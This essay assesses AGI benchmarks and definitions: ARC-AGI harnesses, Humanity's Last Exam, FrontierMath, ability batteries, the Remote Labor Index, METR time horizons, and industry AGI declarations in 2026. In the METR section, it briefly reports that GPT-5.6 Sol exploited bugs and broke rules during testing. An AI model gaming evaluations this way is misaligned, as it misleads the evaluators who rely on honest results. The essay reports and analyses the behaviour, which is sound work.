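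Version 2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People need a few minutes per puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds in version 1. The public reasoning models of the time scored below 10%, but by September 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 models at 95%.

Training on similar puzzles probably explains part of that rise. ARC Prize keeps the scoring puzzles secret, but a company can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them, and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. The puzzle files represent colours as digits. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model wrote about "Green (3)", although nobody had told it which digit meant green. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize can't say how much this raised the scores, or whether it was deliberate.

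### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made the games turn-based so that quick reactions wouldn't matter.

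Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practising on the public ones helps less than it did with the puzzles.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions, a model that took 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

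ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These two numbers measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Individual players often failed. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

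OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The models of March 2026 were still far behind, but a system that matched a typical member of the public would have scored far below 100%. ARC-AGI-2 had a similarly loose standard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the benchmark's reported average human success rate of 75% seems to come mostly from the large public set.

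### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 of the private games less than six months after the launch. It used two harnesses and varied how much the model reasoned before each move. ARC Prize published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
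| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra reasons privately before it replies. The standard harness discards this reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes Astra wrote down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves the private reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, presumably because Astra didn't work out the game again at every move. At the high setting, the adapter also cut the total cost from $40,705 to $18,817, which is about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

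OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It found that the official harness also dropped the oldest moves from the model's view as a game went on. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons between models require standard settings.

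The higher score seems better for comparing models with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, but a model run in the standard harness can't. The standard score therefore partly measures a real skill that the testers didn't need, which is writing instructions that can be followed with no other memory of the task. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win even under these conditions.

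ARC Prize has good reason to distrust harnesses, because their designers can build the solution into them. Before the launch, it hired researchers to write harnesses after seeing only a few of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness suited some games but had not made the model better at games in general. This objection applies much less to the adapter, which contains no advice about games and uses memory features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the adapter's role, because the adapter let Astra remember its ideas but did not supply them.

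The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that with the standard harness Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, while ARC Prize's results page lists Fable at 97.7%.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that the best models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

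ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already warned at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It explains that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, whereas the world is complicated and open-ended.

Another reason is that the score leaves out prior experience. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account everything a system knew and practised beforehand, but the score counts only actions taken during the game. Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text and code, and the human testers had years of experience too. The score shows that Astra adapts quickly to a new game given what it already knows, but it can't show that Astra needed as little experience as a person to become so adaptable.

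Specialized systems can also do well on these tests. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, which scored 45% on version 1. A person who solved that many puzzles could also hold a conversation, but this network can do nothing except solve puzzles. It scored 8% on version 2, so the harder puzzles filtered it out for a time.

By late 2026, competitors were scoring much higher with limited hardware and no internet connection. The winning score on version 2's private puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91%, and the winner of the version 3 competition scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on version 3's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. The entry runs a compressed version of an openly available language model, tests guesses about each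 game in short bursts of moves, and saves confirmed rules in files. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design choices rather than one breakthrough. The language model has broad abilities, but people made most of those design choices with this test in mind, so Goodhart's law applies to the score.

Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is more demanding than any fixed test, because designers can keep looking for weaknesses after AI beats each version. ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. If most people can't come up with the ideas either, ARC-AGI will lose its main advantage over the tests its designers have criticized.

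### Exams that almost nobody could pass

Humanity's Last Exam takes the opposite approach. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected about 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In September 2026 the AGI Society listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools such as web search. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, also with tools.

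The early scores were low partly because the organizers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Newer models didn't have exactly the same gaps, which may explain some of the later rise, but the rise is far too large for that to be the only cause.

A human specialist might answer the questions in her own field and very few others, so a low score is no evidence against general intelligence. A high score shows knowledge and reasoning across more subjects than any one person has mastered. But the exam covers a much wider range of subjects than of tasks. Each question has a known, short answer that a computer or another model can grade. No question requires deciding what is worth studying, learning something over several weeks, or persuading a colleague.

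FrontierMath, from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a large number that would be hard to guess. When it was released in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch later added Tier 4, which contains harder, research-level problems. OpenAI now says that Astra's score on Tier 4, 97.6% before rounding, has reached the ceiling.

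Unlike the open problems that AI solved in 2026, each FrontierMath problem has an answer that someone already knows. FrontierMath also grades only the answer, whereas Lean checks every step, so a model can get credit for a correct number reached by a faulty argument. Its main advantage over a famous theorem is that it has many problems, so a model that solves nearly all of them is unlikely to have been lucky, although they all test mathematics.

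### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test in which excellence at mathematics could earn only a limited share of the marks. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which they base it, arranges human abilities in three layers. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning are in the middle, and narrow skills are at the bottom. The test uses ten broad abilities:

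- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, and retrieving them
- visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

"A Definition of AGI" adapts tasks from tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57. The paper's many co-authors include the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence tests.

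The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90% in eight abilities and zero in the other two. Its arithmetic mean is 72%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero.

| Scores in the ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 72% in all ten | 72% | 72% |
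| 90% in eight, 0% in two | 72% | 0% |
| 90% in eight, 1% in two | 72% | 37% |
| 90% in eight, 10% in two | 74% | 58% |

The arithmetic mean gives the first two systems the same score, though they would behave very differently. If the second one's zeros were in storing and retrieving long-term memories, it could never learn a job by doing it, however well it reasoned. The geometric mean separates the two systems because a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero, but this can also make the score misleading. Moving from 0% to 1% in two abilities would make little practical difference, yet it raises the overall score from zero to 37%. A deaf adult might score zero in auditory processing, and therefore zero overall, despite obviously having general intelligence.

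No formula can distinguish the abilities a mind needs from those it can do without. The equal weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues use them to reward breadth, but they make speed count as much as reasoning. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total. For instance, GPT-5's total of 57 out of 100 doesn't show that it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

### Levels and profiles

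In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance and its generality separately.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
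| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

Each level has a narrow and a general form. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are at the virtuoso level of narrow AI, while the paper classed the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI" because they could attempt almost anything but did many tasks poorly. Using a scale instead of a yes-or-no question lets people describe progress without agreeing on when AGI arrives.

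To turn the scale into a test, someone still has to choose the tasks and measure how skilled adults do on them. A "competent AGI" only has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so a system that completely lacks two abilities might qualify. The paper does count learning new skills among the abilities that matter.

DeepMind's 2026 paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell and colleagues, proposes testing AI systems on ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks for each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults. They would then report a profile showing where the system falls in the range of human scores for each faculty.

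Measuring people on the same tasks prevents the confusion over ARC-AGI-3's "100%", because it shows how many adults would fail. But the results still depend on which faculties are tested. DeepMind's list includes social cognition and metacognition, which are not among the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. A model that solves problems well but can't tell when it is wrong could therefore look more complete on the Hendrycks list than on DeepMind's, even if both teams tested it perfectly.

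### Whether models have a general factor

Researchers can test AI models for something like the human g factor by treating each model as a test-taker. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. He had enough data to compare 28 pairs of benchmarks. In every pair, models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. The average correlation was 0.82 (the maximum is 1).

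He then calculated a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models in test results. For 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the factor accounted for 90% of the differences. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–60%.

This does not show that models are more general than people. Companies try to improve everything from one release to the next, so unrelated abilities can rise together over time. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related in a school with pupils of all ages because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the share fell to 77%.

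The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop from one period to the next in how much the factor explains. It accounted for 92% of the differences on the five benchmarks among models released in the year to March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies trying different designs and specialities. Each of these figures is based on only seven models. A later figure of 64% is based on four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer says he can't confirm a second factor statistically. The decline is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and doesn't include models from 2026.

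Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as a trade-off between abilities. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero. The correlations between five such sets of scores would average about −0.25 even without any real trade-off, and he reports −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, which suggests that reasoning and routine execution are partly separate in models.

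A larger analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), gives a more modest estimate. Across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call this factor general achievement rather than general intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly measure what a model has learned and give little evidence of how well it handles something new. A model trained on more and better data could score higher on all 12 without learning anything faster.

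These calculations leave out any ability that all models lack. If every model scores zero on a test of storing long-term memories, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on any other test. A battery of tests that models do fairly well on could therefore yield a very strong general factor even if every model lacked an essential ability.

### Tests built for people

Human intelligence tests are short because they rely on correlations between abilities. A psychologist may ask a child to define a few dozen words, and the result is also evidence of how well she reasons and learns. A language model trained on every dictionary could define all the words without having those other abilities.

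This is a serious objection to giving a model an IQ test and reporting the result as its IQ. The general factor in model scores doesn't remove the objection, because that factor comes from other tests and may have other causes.

The two batteries partly address this problem by not inferring one ability from another. Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory of human intelligence as a list of what to test, then test each item separately. If they had assumed that abilities go together, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics would have hidden its missing memory. Instead, they report its "jagged" profile as one of their main findings. DeepMind's framework also tests each faculty separately and compares the results with a human sample, without requiring a system to have a human pattern of strengths.

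The answer works between abilities but not within them, because a battery still has to test each ability, such as memory or social cognition, with a limited number of tasks chosen because they work for people. A person who can repeat a list of words after an hour can usually remember a conversation too. For a machine, that connection needs separate evidence, especially if its developers have trained it on similar lists.

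ARC-AGI has the same weakness despite its unusual design. In people, skill at puzzles with shapes and patterns correlates with many other abilities, but the Tiny Recursive Model had only the puzzle skill. Adding more kinds of tasks would help, as would changing the tasks often enough that nobody could train for them. Makers of AI test batteries could also check predictive validity, as psychologists did by comparing people's test scores with their performance at work. They could use a new model's scores to predict how well it will do a job that its developers hadn't prepared it for, and publish the prediction before anyone tries the model on that job.

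## Paid work as a measure of general ability

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal that, to pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". People could then measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Nilsson's lecture slides list very different occupations, including financial examiner, receptionist, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the employment test more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree as people do.

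Paid work is an appealing measure of general ability partly because nobody designed jobs as tests for machines. Even a routine office job combines reading, planning, remembering and dealing with people, and an employer who pays for the work has good reason to notice if it is bad.

### What the economic definitions measure

OpenAI's charter is less demanding than Nilsson in one respect, since it requires only "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify how to measure "most". In an economy where 70 people earn $30,000 a year and 30 earn $100,000, a system that could do only the better-paid jobs would cover 30% of the jobs but 59% of the wages. It would be AGI if "most" refers to pay, but not if it refers to jobs. Anthropic's Ben Mann avoids this ambiguity by weighting jobs by pay.

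Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more specific test in 2023. An AI system would get $100,000 and have to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would need to find a product, deal with a manufacturer and attract customers. This is a good test of whether a system can pursue a vague goal over a long period, but a single pass would be hard to interpret. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten, so if 50 systems simply gambled the money, about five would pass. Retail is less random than gambling, but guessing which product will become fashionable also takes luck. Most people, including most shopkeepers, would fail the test, and so would most copies of a capable system if thousands tried at once, because they would compete for the same customers.

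The profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, reportedly $100 billion, is an even weaker measure of generality. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about that much profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as a sign that it had built AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

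### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the best-known attempt to turn the employment test into a benchmark, though it covers only freelance work done on a computer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam, released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, which left 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. All but ten of the projects are secret.

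Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished version. The agent gets only the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the judges accept the agent's work.

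The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Almost all the AI work in the first round was bad, and two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would have agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement will be much more informative now that agents complete a substantial share of the projects. It may also be lower, as Mazeika and colleagues expect, because better work takes longer to assess and the judges spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison.

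| Agent or model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also describes better harnesses. With these harnesses, each model could use more than 30 professional programs on a full desktop computer, and had up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Some of the increase since 2025 therefore probably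 comes from the tools and the critic rather than the models.

### Why a model can excel at mathematics and fail at freelancing

GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where very few people could solve a single problem, but completes only about a fifth of these freelance projects. To most people, designing a logo or drawing a floor plan sounds much easier than research-level mathematics.

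File formats explain at most a small part of the agents' failures. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the agents' submissions contained corrupt, empty or unusable files. Even if all of these had otherwise been good enough, agents would still have failed about four-fifths of the projects. Of all submissions, 46% were of poor quality and 36% had missing parts. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

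Difficulty with software probably matters more. The AGI Society lists a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, so Astra fails more than a quarter of those tasks, leaving aside whether the results look professional. A model that can't reliably use a 3D design program may try to work around it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures.

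The scoring also makes the gap look larger. FrontierMath asks for one answer, but a client may reject a project over any of dozens of details. If a project has 30 requirements and a system has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 30 only 21% of the time. With a 97% chance on each, it would succeed 40% of the time. A modest difference in reliability could account for the whole gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* fits this explanation. On 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, Astra scores 73.1% but has a pass rate of only 42.6%, which suggests that it often gets most of a task right.

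Strict scoring can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake in any step of a hard mathematics problem can also ruin the answer. But in mathematics, a model can often catch its own mistakes, for example by computing the same quantity in two ways. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their work, especially when checking required looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. Developers can also automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for a tasteful engagement ring design.

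The available evidence suggests that lenient judging is a greater danger than human prejudice against machine-made work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models' work matched that of human judges. It then accepted two to three times as much work from two newer models as people did. For instance, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. An automated judge that can't operate the design software can't discover that a beautiful picture doesn't match the design model behind it.

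The contrast therefore seems to reflect a real difference in ability, which strict scoring exaggerates. Other tests support this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra led on mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so its performance is uneven even on conventional benchmarks. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

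But a score of 21% doesn't show that Astra is less capable than a typical person, because the index compares it with a different specialist on each project. An experienced animator would probably fail most of the architecture, audio and data projects, and an educated adult with no professional training in any of these fields might fail nearly all 240. The index is a reasonable test of whether one system can replace the whole freelance market, but it is much too hard as a test of whether a system matches one person. Researchers could estimate what one person would score by asking individual people to attempt a random sample of the projects, with time to learn the software.

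### How long a task would take a person

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress on work by the length of the tasks a model can do. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

To find a model's time horizon, METR times experts on tasks that mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Suppose a model has even odds of success on two-hour tasks, and those odds halve whenever task length doubles. It would succeed on 33% of four-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes.

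The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

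The original tasks soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even an expanded set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also made some results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the testers scored runs in which it had exploited bugs or broken the rules.

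In November, METR published results for a new set of much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long after a year. METR estimated the human times for most of the new tasks, because paying experts to spend weeks on each would be slow and expensive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally difficult, since going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

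The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This is roughly true in programming, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. For example, a skilled musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which current models still can't do, while a model may need only minutes to make a digital painting that would take a person hours. We therefore can't use a one-week time horizon, which applies to well-defined technical tasks, to predict how a model would do at a week of freelance work in general.

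METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers might use, and the staff found none of the designs good enough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are tentative because there are only a few such tasks. The models are improving, however. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

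### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI has better evidence about one kind of paid work, because its researchers hand real tasks to AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average hides large differences between kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a trained model. Someone who saw only the monitoring tasks might conclude that AI had nearly automated the job.

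The tasks behind these figures, unlike those in most benchmarks, were not simplified so that a computer could score them. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate overstates what agents could do with the whole job if researchers give them only tasks that seem suitable, and it understates progress if researchers move on to harder tasks as the agents improve. Whether the agents worked unaided also matters. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that people had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

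An agent that succeeds at fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks seems much less capable than one with a time horizon of a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Part of the difference may come from the 80% standard. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or too vague for anyone to do, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%. Naam acknowledges impossible tasks as a possible objection. METR offers another explanation. Its tasks are self-contained, and the experts it times are slow because they know no more about the task than a new contractor would. An employee who knows the company's code might do the same work much faster, so the task would count as much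 shorter inside OpenAI.

### Prices, laws and unpaid work

Narayanan and Kapoor object that economic definitions describe the world more than the system, and this applies to Nilsson's test too. If his fraction of jobs is the fraction that machines actually hold, a law requiring a doctor to sign every prescription would lower it, however good an AI's diagnoses were.

When a machine can do some kind of work cheaply, the price of that work usually falls, so it makes up a smaller share of all economically valuable work. An AI could therefore take over one task after another while its share of the total, at current prices, hardly grew. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by valuing each project at what a client paid a person for it. Measuring by value can still give a different result from counting projects. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the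 total value ($1,720 of about $144,000) because it succeeded mainly at cheap ones.

Much work is physical or unpaid. Nilsson included cleaners, but the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks leave out physical work. Measures based on wages also leave out unpaid work such as raising a child or caring for a sick parent, which requires judgment, patience and an understanding of other people. Someone who has done only this kind of work has general intelligence, and so would a machine that could do it.

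### Tasks and jobs

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole jobs. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. But a freelance designer may spend much of a week finding out what the client wants, and will remember it for the next commission.

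This matters most for the abilities that the remaining tasks don't require. A model that can't form long-term memories can still complete a project if everything it needs is in the brief, so it could get a perfect score on the index despite a serious gap in general ability.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end programming (writing the code that runs on a website's servers) because judges couldn't easily assess it in a browser. Agents are good at programming, so this exclusion, unlike some of the others, might have lowered their scores.

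Partial automation can still have large economic effects. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in a job, an employer might need only one person where there used to be several. The job would fail Nilsson's test because it still needs a person, even though the other workers had lost their positions.

### Whether a collection of specialists could pass

François Chollet's objection to economic definitions also applies here, since a company could in principle pass by bundling a separate program for each occupation into one product. Modern agents already rely on some specialized tools, such as image generators and audio editors.

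Mazeika and colleagues answer this with the history of the calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the new jobs they retrained for. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the same general skills as people, and could learn new jobs as they appeared. The condition about overfitting is essential because it excludes a product made of hundreds of narrow programs. The argument therefore works only if testers can distinguish such a product from a system with general skills.

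Secret and varied projects make it harder to tailor a system to the test. A developer can spend years on a single theorem or game, but no single technique will produce an animated advertisement, a floor plan and a data dashboard. A narrow system might do well in one category but would score close to zero in the others. This is the main advantage of paid work over the milestones in mathematics and art, and it makes a very high score on the index hard to explain without broad ability.

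A low or middling score is more ambiguous. In 2025 the successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data work, so a few good specialized tools might have scored the same 2.5%. Even 41% could mean a system is fairly good at everything, or excellent in some categories and useless in the rest. Publishing the results for each category would show which is true of Fable 5.2.

A large enough collection of specialists could still get a high score, because the index contains only work that already exists. Employers could test for this by giving the system a job that didn't exist when its developers trained it, along with the instructions and practice they would give a new employee.

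## Expert declarations, surveys and bets

Most people who wonder whether AGI is close go by what experts say rather than studying benchmark rules. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry said that AGI was already here.

### The September declarations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra.

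Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with Astra or the model just before or after it. He also said that OpenAI had once imagined a point that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that things had not turned out that way.

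In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI, by which he meant an AI that could create a billion-dollar company. R&D World reports that the company could be an app that goes viral and then "kind of dies away", and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's September post didn't mention this standard. Nobody had shown that Astra could meet it. Better standards were available. Fortune (2026) notes that Google DeepMind had published its framework of ten faculties days before the podcast came out.

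OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch results left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work.

### How much a declaration is worth

The value of an expert's statement as evidence, like that of a test result, depends on how likely the expert would be to make it if it were false. Huang sells the chips that AI companies use, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised hundreds of thousands more in the same post. By Roytburg's count, he had also declared AGI twice before. Suppose an observer thinks Huang would be 90% likely to declare AGI if it had arrived and 60% likely if it hadn't. If the observer previously saw a 20% chance that AGI had arrived, Huang's post should raise that estimate to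 only 27%.

Gary Marcus answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus isn't neutral, since he is a known sceptic and has money on a related bet, but his complaint that Huang gave no evidence and no definition is correct and easy to check.

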